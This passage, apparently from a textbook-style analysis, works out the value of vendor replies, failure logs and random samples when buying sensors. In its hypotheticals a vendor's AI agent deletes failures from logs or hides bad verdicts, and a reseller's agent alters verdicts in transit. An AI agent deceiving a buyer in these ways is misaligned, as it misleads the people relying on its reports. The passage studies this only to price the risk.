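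The sample is also sensitive to misreading. If the agent wrongly counts 5% of working sensors as failed, a good vendor's sample reaches the three-failure limit 68% of the time, and using the sample leaves the buyer about €725 worse off than having no information. A person can prevent this by reviewing the flagged records.

Suppose A's agent removes failures from the log with probability s when A's sensors are bad. The log's net value is then 3,600 − 3,780s. If the agent always does this (s = 1), the net value is −€180, because the buyer pays €40, learns nothing from the records and still sometimes misreads them.

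A vendor's agent that hides bad news in a verdict may hide it in the log just as often. In that case s equals 1 − h, and the log is worth 3,780h − 180, which is less than the verdict's 4,200h for every value of h. Asking for the log helps only if A finds it harder to remove bad news from the records than to reply "good". The random sample keeps its value only if the buyer draws it from a complete list.

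Suppose A's verdict and log both reach the buyer through a reseller's agent, which forwards the log unchanged but turns one "bad" verdict in ten into "good". The verdict is then worth €3,780h, so the log is worth more whenever h is below 0.95, rather than 0.86. If the reseller's agent also turns one "good" verdict in ten into "bad", even a completely honest verdict is worth only €3,080, so the log is worth more whatever the value of h.

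### The general rule

For any purchase, the buyer can compare replies by calculating

net value = expected cost of the best order without the reply − expected cost of the best order with it − cost of getting and reading it.

The last term includes the bill for using the model, staff time, and any delay or access fee. The buyer should choose the request or sequence of requests with the highest net value, and make none if every net value is negative.

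Even an accurate reply has no value for this decision if it can't change what the buyer orders. If A charged €35, its sensors would cost €67 each even at an 8% failure rate, less than B's €68. The buyer should then order from A without asking about failures, unless it wants the records for a later decision.
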